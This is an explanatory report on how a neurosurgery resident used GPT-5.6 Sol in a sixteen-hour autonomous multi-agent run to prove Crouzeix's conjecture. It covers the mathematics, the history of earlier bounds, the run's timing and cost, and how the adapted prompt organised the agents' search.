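# How Jin Shanmu used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove Crouzeix's conjecture

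## The conjecture, the doctor and the model

Crouzeix's conjecture, a problem in matrix analysis, concerns how large a polynomial of a matrix can become. The French mathematician Michel Crouzeix proposed it in 2004, and for 22 years nobody could prove it or find a counterexample. In July 2026 Jin Shanmu, a neurosurgery resident in Beijing, gave the problem to OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.6 Sol and left it to work alone for about sixteen hours. The model produced the decisive part of a proof during that run, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What Does the AI Proof of Crouzeix's Conjecture Mean for Research Mathematics?* Jin's first preprint is dated 27 July. Many reports place the run in August because it became widely known only then, through an essay by two specialists, Alex Townsend of Cornell University and Anne Greenbaum of the University of Washington.

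### What the conjecture says

The matrices in question are square tables of complex numbers, with n rows and n columns. A matrix A turns a vector x, which is a list of n complex numbers, into another vector Ax. The length ‖x‖ of a vector is the square root of the sum of the squared absolute values of its entries. The operator norm of A is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector:

‖A‖ = max ‖Ax‖ over all x with ‖x‖ = 1.

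Square matrices can be added and multiplied, so a polynomial can be applied to a square matrix. If p(z) = z² + 3z + 2, then p(A) = A² + 3A + 2I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The result p(A) is also a matrix, so it has an operator norm. Computing that norm directly can be laborious, but the conjecture relates it to the values of p at complex numbers, which are easy to compute.

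An obvious place to evaluate p is at the eigenvalues of A, the numbers λ for which Ax = λx holds for some nonzero vector x. For a normal matrix, meaning one with a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, this works perfectly, and ‖p(A)‖ is the largest |p(λ)|. For other matrices it can fail completely. Take the 2×2 matrix

A = [0 1; 0 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. It sends the vector (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, 0), and its only eigenvalue is 0. With p(z) = z, the value of p at the eigenvalue is 0, yet p(A) = A is not the zero matrix, and no multiple of 0 can bound its norm. A useful bound needs a larger set than the eigenvalues.

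Crouzeix's choice was the numerical range, which some authors call the field of values:

W(A) = {x*Ax : ‖x‖ = 1}.

Here x* is the conjugate transpose of x, which is x written as a row with each entry replaced by its complex conjugate, so x*Ax is a single complex number. As x runs through all vectors of length one, these numbers fill W(A), a closed, bounded region of the complex plane. W(A) contains every eigenvalue, because Ax = λx gives x*Ax = λ when x has length one. By the Toeplitz–Hausdorff theorem, it is also convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. W(A) is the smallest convex set containing the eigenvalues when A is normal, and is usually larger otherwise.

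The conjecture, now a theorem, is that for every square complex matrix A and every polynomial p,

‖p(A)‖ ≤ 2 max |p(z)|, with the maximum over all z in W(A).

The factor 2 is the same for a matrix with two rows and one with a million, and for a polynomial of any degree.

Jin, in *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* (2026), and Weisstein, in *Crouzeix's Conjecture*, also use the small matrix above to show that the factor cannot be lower than 2. With p(z) = z again, p(A) = A, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, 0). The result has length |x₂|, which is at most 1 for a vector of length one and equals 1 for (0, 1), so ‖p(A)‖ = 1. The numerical range consists of the values x*Ax for vectors of length one, and here x*Ax is the conjugate of x₁ times x₂. Because |x₁|² + |x₂|² = 1, the absolute value of this product is at most 1/2, and it equals 1/2 when both entries have absolute value 1/√2. Varying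 the sizes and complex phases of the entries gives every point within 1/2 of 0, so W(A) is the disc of radius 1/2 around 0. The largest |p(z)| on this disc is 1/2, so the two sides of the inequality 1 ≤ 2 · 1/2 are equal, and any constant below 2 would make it false.

For most polynomials, a factor smaller than 2 is enough. With the same matrix and p(z) = 1 + z, the norm of p(A) is about 1.618 and the maximum of |p| on the disc is 1.5, so a factor of about 1.08 is enough. The conjecture is about the worst case over all matrices and all polynomials, which made numerical experiments natural. Overton (2021), in *Local Minimizers of the Crouzeix Ratio*, studied the inverse ratio, the maximum of |p| on W(A) divided by ‖p(A)‖. The conjecture is that this ratio never falls below 0.5, so a single matrix and polynomial with a ratio of 0.49 would have refuted it.

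Specialists often phrase the matter through spectral sets. A closed, bounded region K that contains the eigenvalues of A is a C-spectral set for A if

‖r(A)‖ ≤ C max |r(z)|, with the maximum over all z in K,

for every rational function r (a quotient of two polynomials) that stays finite on K. The classical example is von Neumann's inequality: if ‖A‖ ≤ 1, then the unit disc is a 1-spectral set for A. In an abstract for Washington University in St. Louis' *Szego Seminar*, Georgia Corbett introduced Crouzeix's question from there, by asking what happens when one exchanges the disc for another set. In this language the conjecture is that W(A) is always a 2-spectral set. The 2×2 example fits both statements. Its norm is 1, so the unit disc serves with constant 1, and W(A), a disc of half that radius, serves with constant 2.

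Numerical analysts often approximate a complicated function of a matrix, such as its exponential, by a polynomial. The inequality turns the error of that approximation on a region of the plane into a bound on the error for the matrix. It gives similar bounds for GMRES and other Krylov methods, which solve large systems of linear equations by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the matrix. 网易's *困扰数学圈22年的难题，居然被协和实习医生解决了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proof, also mentions this use.

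### From 11.08 to 1 + √2

In 2004, Crouzeix proved the inequality with the constant 2 for 2×2 matrices and, in the same paper, conjectured it for all sizes. A 1975 result of Okubo and Ando already covered every matrix whose numerical range is a disc. For matrices in general, mathematicians first had to find any constant that did not grow with the size of the matrix, and then lower it. Crouzeix reached 11.08 in 2007, and a decade later he and César Palencia lowered it to 1 + √2, or about 2.414.

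Both results rest on an integral that Bernard and François Delyon introduced in 1999. Specialists call it the double-layer potential; this report calls it the double-layer calculus. The integral is taken around the smooth boundary of a convex region slightly larger than W(A) and containing it. If f is a polynomial, or any other analytic function, with |f(z)| ≤ 1 on that region, the integral averages the values of f around the boundary, using matrices as weights. Because the region is convex and contains W(A), these weights are positive, which for a matrix P means that x*Px is never negative for any vector x. After scaling, they add up to the identity matrix. The average, Φ(f), therefore has norm at most 1.

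If Φ(f) were equal to f(A), the constant would be 1 and the story would end there. What the integral actually delivers is a mixture:

2Φ(f) = f(A) + g(A)*.

Here g is a second analytic function, computed from f, and the star again denotes the conjugate transpose. The left side has norm at most 2. The difficulty of the whole problem is using the bound on the sum to bound its first term, because the second term might cancel part of the first.

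In 2007 Crouzeix bounded the second term on its own, showing that 2Φ(f) and f(A) differ by at most 9.08 in norm (Lorist and Schwenninger, 2026, *A Solution to Crouzeix's Conjecture*). Adding the 2 from the left side gives a bound of 11.08.

Crouzeix and Palencia's new ingredient was that g, too, satisfies |g(z)| ≤ 1 on the region, a consequence of convexity. The step from there to 1 + √2 is short enough to give in full, in a version that Thomas Ransford and Felix Schwenninger published in 2018. Let κ be the largest value that ‖f(A)‖ takes for any permitted f, choose an f that attains it, and write T = f(A). Taking the conjugate transpose of the identity above gives T* = 2Φ(f)* − g(A). Substitute this for the second T* in the product T\*TT\*T:

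T\*TT\*T = 2T\*TΦ(f)\*T − T\*Tg(A)T.

The left side has norm κ⁴. The first term on the right has norm at most 2κ³, since Φ(f)* has norm at most 1 and each of the three other factors has norm κ. In the second term, Tg(A)T is the function f·g·f applied to A. That function has absolute value at most 1 on the region, so Tg(A)T has norm at most κ by the definition of κ. The remaining factor T* has norm κ, so the second term has norm at most κ². Hence κ⁴ ≤ 2κ³ + κ². Dividing by κ² gives κ² ≤ 2κ + 1, so κ ≤ 1 + √2.

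The research papers credit Crouzeix and Palencia with the value 2.414, but 凤凰网's *中国医生用GPT-5.6破解22年数学难题，Crouzeix本人确认正确* (2026), another Chinese report, credits it to a week-long workshop at the American Institute of Mathematics in 2017.

Over the next nine years, nobody found a constant smaller than 1 + √2 (about 2.414) that worked for all matrices. Mathematicians did prove the full conjecture for particular families, including perturbed Jordan blocks (close relatives of the 2×2 example in higher dimensions) and certain 3×3 matrices with an elliptical numerical range. They also showed that for each matrix size n, some constant below 1 + √2 works. In 2025, Bartosz Malman and colleagues showed that the same holds for each fixed shape of the numerical range, which implies that no matrix attains 1 + √2. But their work also contains a family of increasingly thin quadrilaterals for which the improved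 bounds approach 1 + √2, so these bounds did not yield a smaller constant for all matrices.

There was also reason to think that applying the Crouzeix–Palencia estimate more carefully would not help. Jin's paper cites an earlier example in which the abstract form of that estimate is exact at 1 + √2, so a proof of the constant 2 had to use some information about f(A) and g(A) that the estimate leaves out. Jin's preprint gave such a proof, and Emiel Lorist of Delft University of Technology and Schwenninger of the University of Twente posted a different one on 4 August 2026.

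### Jin Shanmu

Jin, who signs his papers Shanmu Jin, is a postdoctoral researcher and neurosurgery resident at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. Yicai Global (2026) describes him as having no formal training in advanced mathematics. According to 网易 and 凤凰网, he took his first degree in geology at Peking University, moved to medicine in 2020, earned a medical doctorate and became a postdoctoral researcher in neurosurgery in 2024. He took the basic mathematics courses that science undergraduates take, and he told Townsend and Greenbaum by email that he taught himself everything beyond them. His research was on transcranial ultrasound, in which waves are sent through the skull. The irregular bone makes their passage hard to handle, and his work on that problem led him to matrix analysis. While studying the subject he came across Crouzeix's conjecture, and he was drawn to its short statement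 and the geometry of the numerical range.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, ChatGPT Work and Lean

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce new text, including computer code and mathematical arguments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, introduces GPT-5.6 as a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest. At the US government's request, OpenAI at first gave access only to a small group of partners. It called Sol "our strongest model yet" and gave it a new "max" setting for reasoning effort, which lets the model spend more time on a problem before answering.

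OpenAI made Sol generally available on 9 July. It used the model to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than half a century and concerns covering the connections of a network with closed loops. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reported that the company timed the proof to coincide with the public release.

ChatGPT Work, the mode that Jin used, came out on the same day as the general release. In an ordinary chat, the model answers a message and then waits for the next one. In Work mode, it takes a goal, breaks it into smaller steps and completes them by itself, for hours if necessary. OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), is aimed at offices. It suggests first tasks such as analysing a gap in a monthly budget and preparing for a sales meeting, and doesn't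 mention proving theorems. Users can follow the work as it proceeds, answer questions and change its direction. In an autonomous run, they do none of this, and the model plans, tries and checks ideas with no human reply in between. Jin thus used a commercial product rather than a laboratory's internal research system, and his first preprint appeared eighteen days after the product's launch.

In such a run, several copies of the model, called agents, can work on separate tasks at the same time. One agent might try to prove an inequality while another looks for a matrix that violates it. GPT-5.6 also came with an "ultra" mode, which can start several subagents that work in parallel, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

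A long argument from a language model can read smoothly and still contain a false step, which the programming language Lean can help catch. An author, human or machine, writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal notation, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the ones before it. The kernel cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one the author meant to prove, so a person still has to compare the two. Formal proofs also rely on mathematics that has already been formalised, which Scientific American has reported is still incomplete for many fields. The mathematics around Crouzeix's conjecture can be formalised, though. In *Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem*, Luo (2026) gave two more proofs at the end of August, both starting from the double-layer calculus, and checked the resulting theorems for polynomials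 and for rational functions in Lean 4, the current version.

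## What happened in the sixteen hours

Most of what is publicly known about the run comes from emails that Jin sent to two specialists, Alex Townsend and Anne Greenbaum. They drew on the emails for *The Neurosurgery Resident Who Proved Crouzeix's Conjecture*, their essay for SIAM News, the newspaper of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. Weisstein dates the essay 15 August, but Chinese reporters were already retelling it on the 13th. Jin also uploaded his prompt to the code-sharing site GitHub, along with a log of the ChatGPT conversation, edited for privacy.

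Jin declined several interview requests from the magazine China Newsweek, according to its article, which 网易 carried on 2 September. 凤凰网 attributes a remark about his mathematical education to an interview, but the remark matches one in his emails.

Jin is also the source of the sixteen-hour figure. Townsend, citing Jin, told China Newsweek that the run in which ChatGPT finally produced the proof lasted that long, but said he did not know the details of what happened during it. The log is therefore the closest thing to a direct record of the run, though Jin prepared it for publication himself.

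### When the run took place

The news reports don't give the day of the run, but other dates narrow it down. Jin posted his first preprint on 27 July, so the run was over by then. It cannot have started before the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work on 9 July. Townsend likewise thinks that Jin's particular route to a proof became possible only around then.

The prompt gives a similar limit. Jin adapted it from the one OpenAI had used to prove the cycle double cover conjecture. Scientific American reported on 14 July that this proof had been released on Friday 10 July, and its article already discussed how OpenAI prompted the model. Jin therefore had about two and a half weeks to adapt the prompt, run the model, go through the result and write a paper.

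On 9 February 2026 he had posted a preprint, *Degeneracy of the Operator-Valued Poisson Kernel near the Numerical Range Boundary*, on how the matrix weights of the double-layer calculus behave near the edge of the numerical range. He had therefore known this calculus, the standard tool for the conjecture, for at least five months when he started the run.

It is unclear whether Jin made earlier attempts that failed. Townsend spoke of the run that *finally* gave the proof, which could describe either a single attempt or the last of many. For anyone who wants to copy the method, sixteen hours is a fair estimate of the machine time such a proof takes only if the first run succeeded. Otherwise, the estimate should include the failed runs.

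### Agents, tools and output

The accounts agree that Jin wrote the task description, started the run and did not intervene before it ended. They are much vaguer about what the model did during the run.

The task description barred the model from using the internet, earlier conversations, material from other projects and local files. This was a written restriction, and ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so 凤凰网's description of it as a physical disconnection from the network is misleading. The model could still draw on earlier mathematics, since a language model retains a good deal of the mathematics in its training text, and the finished proof builds on the double-layer integral of 1999. The restriction kept the agents from looking up papers during the run, including any that discussed the conjecture as an open problem.

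The news reports list what the model could not use, but they do not specify what it could use, including whether Jin's agents could run code. An agent that can run code can test a proposed inequality on thousands of random matrices in seconds and drop it if any matrix violates it. Without code, the agent has to find a counterexample by reasoning.

They do not give the number of agents either. 凤凰网 writes of "a large number", but that describes the instruction in the prompt, and the actual number may have been different. Jin used Work mode, but it is unclear whether he also switched on the "ultra" setting for parallel subagents.

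Both 凤凰网 and the report that 网易 published on 13 August say the model went through tens of thousands of rounds of guessing, refuting and rebuilding. Neither gives a source, and Townsend, who corresponded with Jin, does not claim to know such details. The number is best ignored unless someone can derive it from the log.

Descriptions of what the model produced also vary. The task description allowed the run to end only once the model had a complete proof that had passed its own checks, and Townsend calls it the run that gave the proof. Townsend and Greenbaum credit AI with "the decisive idea" in a passage of their essay that Kottke quotes on his website. Weisstein attributes "the key argument" to GPT-5.6 Sol.

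Jin's own statement is the most specific. In the 7 August version of *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, he credits ChatGPT with one mathematical idea, a choice of points at which to evaluate a matrix-valued function. This choice cancels the troublesome second term of the double-layer identity. He also credits it with help on the exposition, bibliography and typesetting. He does not mention the run, its length or the model version.

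These descriptions are compatible. The model may have returned a full proof in which only one step was new and the rest was standard. It may also have returned the new step with a rougher argument around it, which Jin then completed. The published paper does not show which happened, because it is not a transcript of the model's output. By 7 August Jin had revised it several times and had adopted Elijah Winners's simplification of the central theorem.

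### What the sixteen hours measure

The autonomous run took sixteen hours of wall-clock time. Before it, Jin had to learn matrix analysis, choose the problem, and rewrite OpenAI's prompt. Afterwards, he had to turn the result into a paper that specialists could check. 凤凰网 reported that he needed only about 16 hours to prove the conjecture, which leaves out most of this work. His preprint with the proof came 168 days after his February preprint.

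The figure is also a poor measure of the amount of computing. Agents work in parallel, so in sixteen hours four agents can do a combined 64 hours of work, and forty agents can do 640. The total for this run is unknown because the number of agents is unknown.

Jin's run differed from a chat mainly in that the model also looked for errors in its arguments and decided what to try next. In a chat, the user does this after each reply, so the search moves only as fast as the user can read mathematics. Townsend had often worked this way over the previous year, asking ChatGPT to prove Crouzeix's conjecture. Sometimes it produced an argument that looked complete until he found an error, and sometimes it got stuck at a crucial step. Brett Wick of Washington University in St. Louis compares Jin's run to a research group that keeps track of its failed strategies and referees its own arguments.

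Townsend's failures are weak evidence that Jin succeeded because of the autonomous run, though. Most of Townsend's attempts must have been with older models, and he noticed a clear improvement in mathematics between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. When he tried again on 30 July, ChatGPT searched the web and sent him a link to Jin's preprint, which spoiled the comparison.

A model can also spend hours reasoning between a single message and its reply. If it makes a mistake early on, everything after that may depend on the mistake, and the model has to notice its own error. With several agents, one can look for flaws in another's argument while a third follows an unrelated idea. If they all fail, the run can begin a new round instead of ending with a report that the problem is open.

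Other mathematical results of 2026 show how much the length of such work varies:

- The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* gives just under an hour, with 64 subagents in parallel, for the cycle double cover conjecture.
- Philip Kerger of UC Berkeley got a first proof of a lower bound in convex optimization from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in 148 minutes, or about two and a half hours, as a single answer in an ordinary chat.
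- OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow involved 10,000 autonomous agents, as Kakaes, in *Transformation*, reported, and took 88 hours, according to Live Science in September 2026.

Jin's run lasted more than sixteen times as long as the one on the cycle double cover conjecture, but it may have involved less total work. Even if all 64 of OpenAI's subagents were busy for the whole hour, they did at most 64 hours of work in total, which four agents would match in sixteen hours. The same calculation for Navier–Stokes gives up to 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years of work for a single agent. No plausible number of agents in a commercial ChatGPT account would bring Jin's run close to that.

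A longer run doesn't necessarily mean a harder problem, either. Kerger had worked on his problem off and on for about a year before the model solved it in an afternoon. How long a run takes depends on the model, the number of agents and how soon one of them happens on a good idea.

### Cost and access

Jin's paper and the news reports don't include the cost of the run or the type of subscription he had. OpenAI sells ChatGPT by subscription, so Jin may have paid an amount quite different from the value of the computing he used.

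In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) reports on ten problems that OpenAI solved the same summer with an internal version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI put the cost of each at less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which are charged per token (a short piece of text that the model reads or writes). Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. He also mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens that summer to search for weaknesses in cryptographic methods.

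If Jin's run cost about $2,000 in computing, a mathematician with a modest research grant could pay for a few such runs, but many graduate students could not afford one. The estimate is rough, because Astra is a different model and nobody outside OpenAI can say how long its runs were compared with Jin's.

Wick expects access to become a serious source of inequality in mathematics if results depend on the best models, long autonomous runs and many parallel agents. Pure mathematics has needed little equipment until now, so in principle someone at a small college could attack the same theorem as someone at a leading research university. Wick thinks researchers will soon be divided between those whose system can work by itself for days and those who have only a limited chat model. He likens the difference to having or not having time on a supercomputer. A well-funded group could search for weeks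 on all its best open problems at once, while a student would have a few hours on one.

Wick is most concerned about graduate students and junior faculty, who have the least power to negotiate for access. Departments will also have to find referees for more results and agree on how authors should disclose the use of AI. But Wick would address access first, because whoever can run long searches now will have the results that need refereeing and disclosure later. To limit the expense, he suggests running cheap trial searches on several problems before committing a large budget to one.

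Jin's case only partly fits this argument. He had no position in a mathematics department, and on this problem a commercial account was enough to get ahead of specialists who had studied it for years. The Navier–Stokes run is a better example of what Wick fears, since very few universities could pay for 10,000 agents. But even a commercial account can be hard to afford if sixteen-hour runs require an expensive subscription, and a mathematician who needs twenty attempts has to pay for all of them.

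## The prompt and how it organised the search

Jin adapted his prompt from the one that OpenAI published with its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. The fullest published description of Jin's version comes from Brett Wick of Washington University in St. Louis, who mostly paraphrases it. The one sentence Wick quotes, an instruction to assume that a proof exists, matches OpenAI's word for word. Wick's account shows which ideas Jin kept, but not how much he reworded the rest of the prompt.

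### OpenAI's prompt

The cycle double cover conjecture is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A bridge is an edge whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two, and a cycle is a loop that visits no point twice. According to the conjecture, every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice.

OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* is two pages long. It opens with definitions of these terms and a statement of the conjecture. It then lists results that do not count as a solution, including proofs for special kinds of graph, computer checks up to a fixed size, and reductions to another unproved conjecture. Mathematicians had already proved the conjecture for some special cases, so a model could easily have offered something similar instead of a full proof. Jin had to replace this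 whole part. For Crouzeix's conjecture, the equivalent near misses would be a proof for 3×3 matrices only, or a proof for all matrices with the constant 2.3.

The rest of the text is about how to run the search, and it barely mentions graphs. OpenAI gave the model up to 64 agents at a time. A root agent reads the prompt, starts the other agents, assigns their tasks and decides what to do with the results. OpenAI let the root agent decide how many agents should follow each strategy, and gave it some rules for noticing when a search is going wrong.

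Judging by Wick's account and a shorter one from 凤凰网, Jin took over nearly all of these rules. The differences are mostly in the details:

| | OpenAI's prompt | Jin's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Outside material | Web search for background and standard theorems only | No internet, earlier conversations, material from other projects or local files |
| Number of agents | Up to 64 at once | Many, with no number in either account |
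| Errors to look for | Seven, nearly all specific to graphs and cycle covers | Gaps, circular reasoning, unjustified assumptions, false intermediate claims |
| Minimum time | Eight hours | None in either account |

OpenAI's text has no equivalent of the bans on earlier conversations, other projects and local files, which Jin appears to have added. His list of errors may have been more specific than the table suggests, since Wick was summarising.

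### What the instructions do

Jin told the model to work the problem out without looking anything up. According to Scientific American, mathematicians who give open problems to language models often find that the model cites failed human attempts instead of doing the work. A web search makes that easier, because almost any page about a famous conjecture mentions that nobody has proved it. OpenAI dealt with this by allowing searches for standard theorems but forbidding the model to look up whether the conjecture was open. Jin allowed no searches at all, so an agent that needed the Toeplitz–Hausdorff theorem, for example, had to recall it from training or prove it again. The drawback is that a language model can misremember the conditions of a theorem, and a quick search would catch the mistake.

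The ban on using earlier conversations and files kept Jin's own ideas from influencing the search. He had been working on the double-layer calculus since at least February, so his account may well have contained notes and unfinished attempts. An agent that read them would probably have continued from where he had stopped instead of finding its own starting point.

Jin also asked for many agents on different routes. Copies of one model given the same problem and information are likely to begin in similar ways. On Crouzeix's conjecture, the obvious start is to try to tighten the argument that gives the bound 1 + √2. Without an instruction to spread out, dozens of agents could spend hours on variations of that attempt. OpenAI addressed this by having the root agent assign substantially different starting points and not tell most agents which approach it currently favoured. An agent assigned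 to study small matrices then keeps doing so, even if the root agent has begun to prefer an integral formula.

Agents that start with different ideas can still converge on the same one. To catch this, OpenAI told the root agent to keep a register of approach families, grouping attempts by their mathematical idea rather than their wording. For instance, one agent might write about positive kernels and another about positive block matrices. These are the same idea, because a kernel is positive exactly when every block matrix of its values is positive. Once the root agent has put both attempts in one family, it can move one of the agents to an approach that fewer agents are trying. It should let families exchange ideas only after each has developed far enough to show its strengths and gaps.

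Wick sees this variety as protection against a model staying with the first plausible idea after it has stopped being useful. But spreading out also takes agents away from a popular idea when it is right. Jin's finished proof starts from the double-layer calculus, which was already the standard tool, so the families may have contributed little to finding the main route. They may have helped with the missing step, or only kept the whole search from getting stuck on an estimate that cannot go below 1 + √2.

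Jin told the agents to abandon any approach that only turned the conjecture into an equally difficult lemma. Such a reduction may make the problem no easier, even though it can look like excellent progress, with ten pages of correct mathematics and only one claim left to prove. An agent that follows the rule has to assess how hard the remaining claim is before it reports success. A simple test is whether the conjecture and the claim imply each other.

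Some equivalent statements are useful because a new form of a problem can be easier to solve. OpenAI's rule therefore makes an exception for a route that brings a new proof of the lemma, and a stalled route counts as blocked rather than dead.

The agents also had to return something definite, such as a lemma, an equation, a construction or a counterexample. If an agent reports only that its approach looks promising, the root agent has nothing to check and may send more agents in the same direction. OpenAI told the root agent to reject such reports, along with any claim that an unproved step was "routine". An agent therefore has to write down the exact inequality it claims, with all its conditions, so that another agent can try to disprove it. A failed attempt is still useful if it produces a counterexample, because the other agents then know that a certain lemma is false.

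Adversarial checking is meant to stop the model from accepting an argument merely because each step sounds reasonable. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) warns that GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, can make mistakes confidently and then defend them. It therefore helps to have one agent write the argument and another look for errors. According to Scientific American, combining several AIs that communicate with each other is a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references.

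A checker does better with a list of likely mistakes. OpenAI named closed routes that use an edge twice and so are not cycles, and simplifications of a graph that accidentally create a bridge. For Crouzeix's conjecture, a good list would include matrices with repeated eigenvalues, which may not have a full set of eigenvectors, and numerical ranges with corners, where the boundary is not smooth. In *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, Jin handles both by first proving the bound for matrices with distinct eigenvalues and for slightly larger regions with smooth boundaries, and then taking limits. A checking agent given these cases would flag any draft that skipped the limits.

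The checker is a copy of the model that wrote the argument, so it may miss the same errors. An argument that passes this check still needs an outside check.

If every approach in a round failed, the root agent had to compare the results, redirect the agents and start another round. Without this rule, the model could stop after one failed attempt and report that the problem was open. OpenAI's text is inconsistent about partial results. One line lets the root agent report its strongest partial result and the exact remaining gap if no proof survives, but the closing lines forbid returning any partial result, which is the rule Jin used.

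A search that is not allowed to stop can also go round in circles, so an agent could reopen an abandoned approach only when it had something new to add. OpenAI's examples are a new mechanism, invariant or construction. An agent returning to an old estimate first had to say what had changed since the last attempt. The rule depends on a record of what has failed and why, which becomes more useful as the run gets longer.

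Wick remarks that variety, adversarial checking and persistence are all ordinary precautions, but that it is notable for someone to specify all of them at once. OpenAI had already done so in its rules for a problem about graphs. Within about two weeks of their publication, Jin saw that these rules could also organise a search in matrix analysis.

### An invented round

An invented example shows how the rules work together. None of it comes from Jin's log.

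Suppose a root agent has started three families on Crouzeix's conjecture. All three try to show that ‖f(A)‖ ≤ 2 for functions f with |f(z)| ≤ 1 on a region slightly larger than W(A).

- The norm family works with the double-layer identity, 2Φ(f) = f(A) + g(A)*. It uses only two facts, that Φ(f) has norm at most 1 and that |g(z)| ≤ 1 on the region.
- The radius family studies the numerical range of f(A) itself. The numerical radius of a matrix is the largest absolute value in its numerical range.
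- The eigenvector family writes A = SDS⁻¹, where D is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues and the columns of S are eigenvectors. Since f(D) has norm at most 1, this gives ‖f(A)‖ ≤ ‖S‖‖S⁻¹‖.

An agent in the radius family returns what looks like a complete proof. Its main lemma is that the numerical radius of f(A) is at most 5/4 for every matrix A and every permitted f. The conjecture does follow from this. Let κ be the largest norm that f(A) can have for a given A. By an identity of Badea, Crouzeix and Klaja, which Jin's paper also uses, the largest numerical radius is then

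½(κ + 1/κ).

This equals 5/4 when κ = 2 and grows with κ from 1 upwards, so the lemma gives κ ≤ 2.

A checking agent accepts that deduction and turns to the proof of the lemma. Halfway through the proof, the author gets the number 5/4 by assuming that f(A) has norm at most 2. This bound is the conjecture itself, so the argument is circular.

Without the faulty step, the lemma has no proof. The identity works in both directions, so the lemma is equivalent to the conjecture and no easier to prove. The known partial result also carries over, since the constant 1 + √2 corresponds to a numerical radius of √2. Lowering the radius bound from about 1.414 to 1.25 is therefore the same task as lowering the constant from about 2.414 to 2. The root agent marks the route as blocked.

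Meanwhile, an agent in the norm family reports that it has lowered the constant to 2.3. Another checker tests the argument on an abstract example in which both of the family's facts hold and the norm is exactly 1 + √2, or about 2.414. Any valid argument from those two facts alone would also have to cover this example, so the argument for 2.3 must contain an error. The root agent then tells the agents to look for information that the two facts leave out, starting with the positivity of the individual matrix weights, rather than try the same estimate again.

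The eigenvector family has a simpler setback. One agent proposes that S can always be chosen so that ‖S‖‖S⁻¹‖ ≤ 2, which would settle the conjecture at once for matrices with distinct eigenvalues. Another tries

A = [0 1; 0 0.1].

Its eigenvectors point along (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are almost parallel, and the smallest possible value of ‖S‖‖S⁻¹‖ is about 20. The proposal is therefore false, and the agent returns this matrix as its result. Work on the family can continue, but it now has to use more than the size of S.

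In the next round, agents do not return to the numerical radius approach until one of them finds a way to bound the numerical radius of f(A) without first bounding its norm.

### Did the prompt make the difference?

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most of OpenAI's prompt is "scaffolding" to get the model to put in the necessary effort. The magazine suggests that the most important line may be the instruction to spend at least eight hours before even thinking of giving up.

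This is doubtful, because the run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder, so the model did not follow the line literally. The instruction may still have kept it from giving up in the first few minutes. But a model only takes its prompt into account, and nothing forces it to carry out every line the way a computer executes a program. Jin's prompt likewise shows what he wanted the agents to do, but only the log could show how closely they followed it.

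The best evidence that the prompt helped is that versions of it led to proofs in two unrelated fields within a month. Both runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model may account for most of the success. There is also a selection problem, because from July anyone could try OpenAI's text on a conjecture, and people whose runs failed had little reason to announce it. Willison complained that OpenAI did not give the number of failures for its ten later proofs, and the same complaint applies here. OpenAI's document contains the prompt that worked but no unsuccessful versions.

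Dmitry Rybin got a result from the same model family in July with much less preparation. He gave GPT-5.6 Pro a few short prompts, and the session produced a counterexample to a conjecture by Goemans about networks in which one source sends goods to several destinations. Planning the traffic is easier if each delivery can be split over several routes, but sometimes each delivery has to stay together. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved that a split plan can always be turned into an unsplit one without raising the load on any link by more than the largest single delivery. Goemans conjectured that this can be done without raising the total cost.

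Rybin's counterexample is a network with seven points, nine one-way links and three deliveries. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture*, verified it in Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean.

Rybin therefore settled an open research question without Jin's two pages of rules about families, audits and rounds. Philip Kerger's bound in convex optimization also came from an ordinary chat, and it was a proof rather than a counterexample. Not every result of this kind needs a prompt like Jin's.

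Having a team of agents argue over the work may still have been necessary for Crouzeix's conjecture, because no finite list of examples can confirm a statement about all matrices of every size, and a single bad step can ruin a long proof. There is little need for such a team with a seven-point network, which is small enough that one can list every route, add up the costs and quickly rule out a wrong candidate. Kerger's case is closer to Jin's in how hard the answer is to check, but Kerger knew his problem well and could judge the answer himself. Jin left the judging to the agents until the run was over.

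Nobody has reported running the same model on Crouzeix's conjecture with and without the prompt, using the same tools and computing time, so it isn't known whether the prompt mattered. Townsend's unsuccessful chats don't settle this, because they differed from Jin's run in much more than the prompt.

A single success is also weak evidence of how often a prompt works. If a prompt succeeds once in twenty runs, one user in twenty will still succeed on the first attempt, and others will hear only about that success. Small changes to a prompt can also affect the results, as *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* found with that earlier model.

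Wick has proposed a better test. He would take a genuine research problem and run several versions of the search on it:

- one that follows Jin's rules as they stand;
- one that leaves open whether the conjecture holds;
- one in which an expert chooses approach families to suit the field;
- one that spends much of its effort on counterexamples and on breaking proposed lemmas.

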